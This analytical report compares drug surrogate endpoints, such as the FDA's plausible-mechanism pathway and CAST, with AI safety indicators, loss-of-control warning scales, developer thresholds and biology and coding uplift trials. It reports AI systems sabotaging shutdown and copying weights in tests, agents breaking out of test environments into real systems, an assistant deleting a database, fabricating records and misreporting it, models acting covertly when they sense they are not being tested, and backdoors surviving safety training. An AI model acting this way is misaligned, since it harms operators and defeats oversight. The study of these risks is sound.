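Treatments designed for a single patient are the strongest current case for relying on mechanism. A baby known as KJ was born with CPS1 deficiency, a genetic disease that leaves the liver unable to clear ammonia from the blood. Doctors gave him a gene-editing therapy made to correct his particular mutation. They could not have run a randomised trial of it because it was made for one child. After treatment, he could process protein from food and his condition improved, according to RAPS (2025).

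Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, used his case to propose a way of approving such treatments. Martin Makary was then the head of the FDA, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for biological products. As an academic, Prasad had co-written several of the critical reviews of cancer surrogates. The proposal has five conditions, which the FDA repeated in similar form in a press release of February 2026:

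1. Doctors have identified the specific abnormality that causes the disease.
2. The therapy acts on that abnormality or on a biological step close to it.
3. Researchers know how the disease progresses in untreated patients.
4. Tests confirm that the therapy reached its target or made the intended edit.
5. Patients improve.

Under the February version, a marker can satisfy the fifth condition for regular approval only if researchers have established that it predicts clinical benefit. King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* explains that the original article called for consistent improvement in patients whose disease steadily gets worse and long remissions in those whose disease comes and goes.

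Despite its name, the pathway does not rely on mechanism alone. The fifth condition requires evidence that the treatment made a difference, judged against the known course of the disease instead of a placebo group. Russo and Williamson could accept this combination of mechanism and difference-making evidence. The mechanism makes it reasonable to draw a conclusion from a few patients, whose results would otherwise prove little.

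The number of successes needed depends on how often patients would improve without treatment. Prasad and Makary wrote that the FDA would move towards approval after success in "several consecutive patients", each given a different tailored therapy. If one patient in 20 would improve without treatment, three consecutive patients would all improve by chance about once in 8,000 attempts. If half would improve without treatment, it would happen once in eight attempts. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* cites milasen, a drug that researchers designed for one child with a rare brain disease, as an example of how hard it is to interpret the outcome in a single patient.

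### Approving versions that no patient has taken

Mechanism makes up much more of the evidence when a company wants to add a new version of an approved therapy. Prasad and Makary gave the example of a disease with 150 different mutations that all have the same effect but might each need their own therapy (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). Testing every version in patients would be impossible.

On 27 October 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on adding new versions to an approved gene-editing product. A company would define in advance how far the product may vary. According to Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), a new version within those limits could usually be added on laboratory data alone if the relationship between laboratory results and effects in patients is well understood and predictable. Otherwise, the FDA would expect clinical data.

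Using results from one gene-editing therapy to judge a nearly identical one is more cautious than going from one drug to another because both improve the same marker. Torcetrapib and statins, for example, had little in common beyond their effects on blood fats. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* reports that Peter Marks, a former head of the FDA's biologics centre, said in 2024 that gene-editing therapies aimed at the liver could be 99.9% identical. If two therapies differ only in the short sequence that guides the edit, most of the unknown ways they affect the body should be the same, and results from patients who took the first already reflect those effects.

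The small difference could still matter, since a new guide sequence might direct edits to the wrong place in the genome. Howick and Aronson discuss a general problem with using mechanisms to extend results, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that a mechanism works the same way in a new case, researchers may already need to know much of what they hoped to infer. Laboratory tests of each new version help, but only for effects that also occur in a dish.

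### Status and objections

The FDA has not finalised any of this. It released the main draft guidance in February 2026, and FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is labelled "Not for implementation". The draft describes how a single trial, together with confirmatory evidence, could meet the existing legal standard of evidence. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes New Evidence Playbook For Individualized Therapies* notes that the draft does not change that standard or create a new kind of approval. Makary and Prasad have since left the agency, but the October draft suggests that their successors intend to continue.

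Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support the framework for mutations that affect one or a few patients, but in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) they worry that it will spread beyond them. The draft says companies must justify the lack of a randomised trial, but Prasad and Makary wrote that the pathway would also be open to some common diseases, and a senior FDA official later said the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. An earlier FDA draft on RNA-based drugs for individual patients was stricter. It required companies to follow a more conventional route once more than a few patients could take such a drug, according to *Molecular Diagnosis to Individualized Therapies in Rare Genetic Diseases*.

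The draft's examples of confirmatory evidence include data on mechanism and proof that the drug reached its target. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2026), whose members study the effects of drugs in large populations, urged the FDA to warn companies that neither is clinically interpretable by itself. The society also complained that the draft sets no limits on extending results from one version to another, and requires findings "robust to exclude chance" without defining the phrase. Its proposed remedies include checking whether related outcomes agree, whether the effect lasts, and whether the findings are consistent with the course of the disease before treatment.

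Patient groups made the opposite complaint to the FDA, that requiring a well-described natural history could exclude many rare diseases, as reported in Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*. ISPE points out that many of these diseases lack good data on untreated patients because most patients receive some kind of care. It suggests comparing new therapies with that care if the expected benefit is large. This seems a sensible compromise. Dropping the requirement would be dangerous, because it would be hard to tell whether a therapy had caused a few recoveries.

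### Would the heartbeat and HDL drugs have qualified?

The table applies the five conditions to what doctors knew before the large outcome trials.

| Condition | Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats | Drugs that raised HDL |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause | No. Extra beats were only a suspected cause of sudden death | No. Heart attacks have several causes, and low HDL is probably not one |
| Therapy acts on the cause | No. The drugs did not repair the damaged heart muscle | No. The drugs changed HDL, whose role was unproven |
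| Known course without treatment | On average, but not for individual patients | On average, but not for individual patients |
| Target reached | Yes | Yes |
| Patients improve | Not shown | Not shown for the CETP drugs |

The fourth condition was the only one that both groups of drugs clearly met. These cases support ISPE's objection, because even drugs that killed people had been shown to reach their targets. Niacin's early success makes it a partial exception in the last row, but it also lowers LDL.

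Ten successful patients in a row would not have exposed the danger either. Encainide and flecainide more than doubled the risk of death or cardiac arrest in CAST. Even so, at the trial's rates, ten patients taking them would all survive ten months without a cardiac arrest about 42% of the time, compared with about 70% on placebo.

### What makes a mechanism more trustworthy

A single known cause helps because it leaves fewer steps between the treatment and the outcome. If one faulty gene produces the disease, correcting the gene removes the need to argue that some intermediate measurement matters. Heart attacks result from decades of interaction between blood fats, blood pressure, smoking and many other factors, so a prediction based on a drug's effect on one of them is more likely to be wrong.

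The known course of a disease shows both whether treated patients have improved and how much they had to gain. The more they had to gain, the larger an unknown harm would have to be to outweigh the benefit. If half of untreated children die of a disease and a therapy prevents all of those deaths, an unknown side effect would have to kill half of the treated children to cancel the benefit. In CAST, even a drug that prevented every death could have lowered the risk of death by only about 3.5 percentage points over ten months, so a fairly rare fatal side effect could outweigh the benefit.

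I think the best reason not to use the pathway for most common diseases is that small trials can miss serious harms. If ten patients take a therapy and none suffers a serious harm, the true risk of that harm could still be as high as 26%, because at that risk all ten would escape it about 5% of the time. Parents of a child with a usually fatal disease might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but accepting it would make little sense for someone whose risk without treatment is 3%.

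Whether a good mechanism leads to a good result depends largely on the therapy having few other effects on the patient, which the five conditions do not directly require. Researchers can never prove that a therapy has no other effects, but they can look for evidence that these are few or weak, such as action in only one organ or a long record of safe use in similar products. Flecainide slows electrical impulses throughout the heart, including in muscle that is short of blood, so researchers looking for other effects had an obvious place to start. Gene editing raises a different concern because an unwanted edit could be permanent and its effects might take years to appear. The February draft already mentions long-term safety studies of gene-editing therapies, and ISPE wants the FDA to consider such studies for other individualised treatments.

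## Which AI indicators rest on mechanism, and how far does the medical comparison apply?

The worst harms people fear from AI have never happened, so there is no record of how they unfold to compare a prediction with. Some AI indicators concern everyday events instead, but an indicator that reliably predicts small failures may be unreliable for catastrophes.

The table sorts five indicators by what supports them. The classification is this reference's own.

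| AI indicator | Target event | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Success with simulated customers | Success with real customers | Measured relation to the outcome |
| Hacking skill in tests | A cyberattack by an AI agent that does national damage | Some measured intermediate links |
| How well monitors catch bad behaviour in tests | Harmful behaviour that nobody notices | Some measured intermediate links |
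| Skill at predicting text | An AI system too capable for people to control | Mostly a causal story |
| Resistance to shutdown in tests | Loss of control | Mostly a causal story |

An indicator can track real outcomes poorly even when researchers have measured the relation between them. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which tests with simulated customers underestimated AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. But researchers could find these errors because they had real customers to compare with.

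Part of the chain from hacking skill to national-scale damage has been observed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No AI agent is known to have done damage on a national scale, so the last step has not been observed. There is even less evidence for the indicators at the bottom of the table, and for treating figures on how much AI research AI systems now do as a sign of runaway self-improvement.

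Public tests are little help in assessing loss of control. Caban also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The evidence on loss of control comes from specialised experiments and from accidents.

### A warning system for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose a warning system based on that evidence. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system goes so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

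Their method comes from Cold War intelligence work. Analysts decided in advance what they would expect to see before an attack, such as troop deployments, and then watched for it. In the same way, an "indicator" in this framework is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an "indication" is a documented case of it. There are seven indicators:

- *Scheming*: covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply.
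- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable users, or getting round human control by working on people or other AI systems.
- *Deception*: systematically creating false beliefs.
- *Self-preserving behaviour*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, tools or money beyond the permitted limits.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not the designers' intention.
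- *Model and behaviour drift*: gradually losing safe behaviour as people use and update the system.

The framework draws on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, plus interviews and two simulated crises. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give documented examples of all seven behaviours. In one, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. In another, a coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, made up more than 4,000 user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion.

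These cases show that the behaviours occur, but not that they lead to loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist.

### What the scale assumes

The framework also has a scale of warning levels, which in shortened form runs as follows.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
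| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, countermeasures ineffective, harm at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that the levels follow how incidents unfold, first in research settings, then in real use, and then widely. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the course of events. The scale therefore rests on the assumptions that the danger grows gradually, shows up in research first, is worse when several indicators occur together, and becomes irreversible only late.

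All of this is plausible, but none of it is based on observing a system lose control. The order may partly reflect where people look, because developers test models before releasing them and so will find most bad behaviour in tests first, whether or not it is an early stage of something worse. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could misbehave first in real use, which would reverse the order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves warn that loss of control might come by an unforeseen route, that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that they may act too fast for people to respond.

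The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scale to three sets of incidents that summer. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests because a test environment mistakenly had live internet access. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

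The third set came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An agent there tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

The think tank rated all these incidents Level 2, but it found three indicators in the open-source case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. According to its own table, three indicators in one case are a sign of Level 4. Level 2 may still be sensible, since the maintainer stopped the attempt and the British testers found no evidence of harm. But the assessors had to decide which signs counted, because frequency, concealment, harm and irreversibility did not increase together in this case, as they must for a single scale to work well.

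Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases as similar systems. Attacks and pandemics have happened many times, so officials can assess how well past warnings worked. No AI system has reached Level 5, so nobody can check whether the lower levels lead there.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers use indicators to decide when to add safeguards or stop. They set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for stronger protection before work continues. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, include a threshold for hacking called Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet it, and the company confirmed this in September. By then OpenAI was revising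 the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google DeepMind had extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common thresholds for the whole industry. It would base them on *perplexity*, along with other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

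perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to 1/5 lowers the perplexity to 5, which is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and argues that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Researchers can measure whether models with lower perplexity are more capable in other ways, but not yet at what perplexity, if any, people would lose control.

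InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. The missed gains resemble a drug's direct effect on patients, which bypasses the surrogate endpoint. A developer could make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity, and a threshold based on perplexity alone would not detect the change.

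To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is easier to test, because researchers can set up cases where they know a model has cheated and count how often the monitor detects it. It is less certain whether the monitor would also detect a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test.

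### From a disabled shutdown script to loss of control

The causal story behind self-preserving behaviour as an AI indicator can rely heavily on assumptions. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran experiments in which the test environment was due to shut down while models were part-way through a task. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not end it for every model. In other researchers' tests, models facing replacement occasionally copied what the test presented as their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server.

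A series of things would have to happen for this to end in loss of control. The markings in the table are our own judgement.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model resists shutdown in a test | Observed | The Palisade experiments |
| 2. A model resists shutdown in real use | Partly observed | The coding assistant concealed its mistake, which is a weaker form of self-preservation |
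| 3. It gains access to outside systems in order to survive | Partly observed | Models gained access in 2026, but to complete tasks |
| 4. It keeps running where its operators cannot reach it | Assumed | Only the copying in tests |
| 5. People do not notice in time | Partly observed | One of the Claude incidents dated from April, and Anthropic reported it in July |
| 6. Once they notice, they cannot stop it | Assumed | Hugging Face contained its intruder |
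| 7. The harm is severe and lasting | Assumed | None |

How far the chain must extend depends on how loss of control is defined. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK AI Security Institute, calls the concept "quite slippery". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. The mildest, Deviation, covers events too small to count as national emergencies, and the other two, Bounded and Strict loss of control, are worse. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible.

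Under a broad definition, loss of control has already happened. Envisioning's *loss of control* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing an AI system that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company as "a real loss of control incident". According to *UK report reveals sharp rise in AI loss of control incidents*, a monitoring project had counted 1,664 cases of AI systems acting against their users' intentions by August 2026. The chain in the table leads to loss of control under a strict definition, and there is no known case of that.

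The second and third links are weaker than the test results suggest. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage, so some of it was probably persistence with the task rather than an attempt to survive. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise concluded that the agents in the summer incidents seemed focused on the task and not on any broader goal. Breaking out to finish a task is still a breakout, but the right response depends on the cause. Better instructions and limits should prevent much of the behaviour if it comes from single-minded work on a task, but they may only conceal a lasting tendency to avoid shutdown.

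Most disagreement about the risk, however, is probably about the later links. Suppose two researchers agree that the first three links have a combined chance of 50% for some future model. One gives each of the last four a 90% chance if the earlier ones hold, and the other gives each a 10% chance. Their estimates for the whole chain are 33% and 0.005%, and many more shutdown tests would do little to narrow that gap.

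People could still lose control of a model that never resists shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss of control does not require any self-preserving behaviour.

### Who already treats AI evaluation as a surrogate problem?

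The Surrogate Science Project studies substitutes for measurements that are too slow, expensive or difficult to make, and it already gives three examples from AI evaluation. Researchers use AI judges in place of human ones. They test safety methods on "model organisms", AI models that they have deliberately given a flaw. They also treat a model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, as a guide to the computation inside it. In each case the substitute may improve while the thing it stands for does not.

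The project's statement does not discuss warning levels or loss of control. The comparison between loss-of-control indicators and the failures of antiarrhythmic and HDL drugs is this report's inference, not a published finding, and there are several good objections to it.

### A warning only has to predict

An indicator used only as a warning has to predict the target event but need not be part of its cause. A smoke alarm, for example, is useful even though silencing it does not put out the fire. CAST discredited drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, but it did not show that extra heartbeats are a poor sign of risk.

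This defends an indicator well if developers only watch it, but they also act on it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development, and holds models back until they meet its standards. If a model does badly on a test and the company pauses, the company is relying on the test only to predict trouble. If it then retrains the model until the model does well, and concludes that the model is now safe, it makes the same three-step inference that misled the cardiologists.

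There is already evidence that this inference can mislead. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a training method meant to stop models from taking covert actions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that covert actions became less frequent, but at least partly because the models recognised that they were being tested. When the models showed less awareness of being tested, they took more covert actions. Some of the improvement on the indicator might therefore disappear in real use. Medicine has only mild versions of this problem, such as blood pressure that rises in a doctor's surgery.

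In another experiment, researchers trained models to behave harmfully in response to a hidden trigger. Safety training did not remove the behaviour and sometimes made the models better at hiding it. A developer who looked only at the test results would have seen an improvement.

### The event may happen once or never

Cardiologists could run CAST because many patients die in the year after a heart attack. Strict loss of control may happen once or never, and nobody would run an experiment to cause it. So even if we knew how often plausible medical markers fail, we couldn't use it to estimate how often AI indicators will.

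But milder events are common enough to study. A developer could randomly assign safeguards to thousands of test runs and count how often agents cross a boundary. The summer incidents all took place with some safety filters off, no real-time monitoring and a route to the internet, so changes to those conditions are candidates to test.

But a safeguard that prevents common, minor incidents will prevent a rare, severe one only if the two have similar causes. Real-time monitoring would probably have stopped many of the actions in the summer incidents, but it might do nothing against a system capable enough to deceive the monitor. Researchers would again need an argument about mechanism to claim that results from minor incidents apply to severe ones.

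### False alarms and false reassurance

In CAST, doctors would have done better to leave the extra beats alone. With AI, waiting for proof might be the worse mistake. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a priority. A rough calculation shows why weak evidence can justify a precaution. If p is the probability of the event, r the share of that probability that a pause would remove, L the loss and C the cost of pausing, then a pause is worthwhile when

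p × r × L > C

With p at 5% and r at one-tenth, a pause is justified if the loss would be more than 200 times as bad as the pause itself. Many people would consider the loss of human control far worse than that. An indicator can therefore be too weak to show that a model is safe and still be strong enough to justify a pause. The medical lesson that doctors should wait for a trial before they act does not apply here.

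Yet a precaution can do direct harm, as a drug can, so it too needs evidence. The doctors who prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs also thought that inaction was dangerous, and they assumed that treatment could only help. The calculation above depends on the same assumption if r must be positive. A pause could increase the risk, making r negative, if it hands the lead to a less careful developer. OpenAI says its pause of September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost" and wants common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one.

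### AI systems change within months

Human bodies have changed very little since 1987, so a result from CAST can still inform treatment today. AI systems change so fast that a finding may be out of date within a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks to this pace.

The Hugging Face incident shows why test results from earlier models may not hold for new ones. OpenAI disclosed that the weakness in its test environment was not new, and that earlier models had encountered the same obstacle and given up. Tests on those models would have suggested that the environment was secure enough. Using old results for a new model is like using a marker validated on one drug to approve another that works differently. New AI models arrive every few months, which makes the medical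 warning more relevant to AI.

AI researchers have one major advantage over doctors. They can run the same model from the same starting point hundreds of times, with and without a safeguard, whereas a patient can't take both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions. Palisade ran o3 a hundred times, and Anthropic found its three incidents by going through 141,006 test runs. Researchers can therefore learn how a safeguard affects an indicator, and measure many of the early links, more precisely than doctors could in the 1980s. But they still have no outcomes for the last links, and measuring the indicator more precisely doesn't supply them, just as knowing the drugs' effect on the marker in CAST didn't show their effect on patients' survival.

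## When AI indicators were checked against outcomes, did they hold?

Some indicators held, but test scores have usually overstated how much AI models help the people who use them. In one laboratory trial, models that had beaten expert virologists on a test did not significantly improve beginners' results. Tests of hacking skill have a better record, since AI agents went on to break into real systems. The evidence is harder to interpret when developers have trained a model to do well on an indicator or used the indicator to decide what to release, because either can change how the indicator relates to the outcome.

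### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

AI companies worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They can't test this directly, so they have relied mainly on written tests. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about experiments that go wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

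A model that knows how to rescue a failed experiment should be able to explain how to a beginner, who should then succeed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

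For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no written protocols and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative chance of success was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without it.

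The trial is stronger evidence against the forecast that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points than against the forecast that AI would multiply it by 2.25. By a standard calculation, the observed rates are compatible with anything from about 10 points fewer successes with AI to 7 points more, so a 15-point gain is very unlikely. But a 2.25-fold increase is within the trial's confidence interval. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

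Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped substantially or not at all.

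*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some problems that rarely affect drug trials: people in the comparison group may use AI anyway, and the models may change during the study. Four people in the internet group reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. The AI group received new models, including GPT-5, partway through, so the result averages over several models. The guidelines also propose a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. The cell-growing result would not meet that level even among people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025).

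### Where the help was lost

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. Even on these tasks, beginners didn't make full use of the models. Those who took the virology test with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone.

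A similar loss occurs with medical advice, and the data allow a rough breakdown of it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people consulted AI models about medical problems.

| Who described the problem, and who decided | Correct condition named | Points lost |
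|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrote a complete description, and the model decided | 95% | |
| Users wrote a single question, and the model decided | 83% | 12 |
| Users had a conversation with the model, and the model decided | 64% | 19 |
| Users consulted the model, and then decided for themselves | 34% | 30 |

People who consulted a model did no better than people without access to one. A more realistic test could have revealed the first 31 points of the loss, because they depend only on what users and models write to each other. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which no test of the model alone can measure. The exact split comes from one trial and may not apply elsewhere.

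Raman and colleagues also describe a trial by Abaluck and colleagues that used a more familiar kind of surrogate. Health workers thought AI assistance improved their notes, and it led them to reconsider which tests to order for conditions such as malaria. But it did not make them better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

The biology trial's result has at least two possible explanations. The obvious one is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach, which fits with both groups rating YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The other is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often made mistakes, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that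 the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

Some participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

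If the main problem was manual skill, newer models may not help beginners much more than the old ones did. If it was wrong advice, the result could already be out of date, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model recommended the right DNA and the right method. But the accuracy of advice is itself only an indicator, and it does not show whether a beginner who followed the better advice would succeed.

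Automation could also remove the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and includes one check in a real laboratory. In that check, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that directed a robot to assemble DNA, and the assembly worked. The beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues could use o4-mini too, and DNA assembly was one of the tasks that proved unexpectedly hard for them. The two tasks were different and the robot result is a single demonstration, but it suggests that the gap between test scores and laboratory results could narrow quickly where robots do the handling.

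### One trial gives one point on the graph

To use test scores as a surrogate for real help, researchers would need to know whether models with higher scores help people more. The 2025 trial compared one set of models with no models, so it supplies only one data point for trial-level surrogacy, which isn't enough to estimate how help varies with scores.

A METR researcher co-led the trial, and METR proposes running a new trial about every six months to check the tests that companies run on each model. The first trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two leading biology tests ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Staff and time are scarcer than money. The trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

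No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published. The AI developer Reflection says it is in the early stages of running one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, helped beginners more than an existing model, Kimi K3. Participants wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and assessors scored the plans against 14 requirements, without any laboratory testing.

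Reflection concluded that neither model offers beginners material help, and said the small sample and one extreme result kept it from concluding more. But a sample too small to distinguish the two models is also too small to show that neither helps, so the trial is inconclusive and should not count as reassurance in a safety decision.

Even a large laboratory trial measures only a step towards the harm that people fear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI. Their estimates of the risk converged after they saw the 2025 result and one another's forecasts. But forecasters who agree can still be wrong, and no outcome yet exists to check the step from laboratory success to an outbreak.

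### Programmers' speed and finished software

Coding provides more outcome data because people use AI for it every day. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

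That result describes early-2025 tools and is now out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools, which METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. A fair comparison group is harder to find as a tool becomes popular. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted to use it. The estimates therefore probably understate the time saved.

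Two field studies in 2026, one by He and colleagues and one by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that coding activity rose far more than software releases. Demirer and colleagues put the increases at up to 180% for activity and 30% for releases, and downloads did not rise to match. The effect was smaller for each measure closer to what users want. Coding activity indicates how much programmers and their tools produce, just as bone density indicated how much bone patients on fluoride had. A company that judged its progress by the amount of code AI writes could greatly overestimate its gains.

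### Hacking tests and real break-ins

Hacking is the clearest case of an AI indicator that was right about the direction of change. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents were rapidly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks without human help in its tests. The break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations became known in July. One had happened in April, before the report, but the institute was right that the ability was real and growing.

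The Hugging Face incident also fits the trend in the scores. Earlier OpenAI models had given up at the same obstacle, so the newer ones were probably more capable, although they may also have been more persistent.

These incidents are evidence that models with high test scores can break into real systems, at least when their safety filters are off and they can reach the internet. The incidents do not show what score should count as dangerous, whether a model with a lower score is safe, or how likely national-scale damage is.

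The tests did not predict the circumstances either. A hacking test usually measures whether an agent can break in when asked, but in July nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. The scores were good evidence of skill, but they did not measure how likely an agent was to use that skill without permission.

### When developers train a model to improve the indicator

In all these cases, researchers measured a model and then looked at what people or agents did with it. The relationship they found may change if developers train models to score well on the measure. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a conference talk, argues that correlation is the wrong thing to check. Optimising a surrogate is useful only while improvements in it match improvements in the target, and a past correlation does not guarantee that they will.

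In the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training cut the share of test runs with a covert action from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But some of that improvement came from the models recognising tests, so behaviour in real use may have improved less.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a trained model acts covertly in 0.1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate is

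0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.35%

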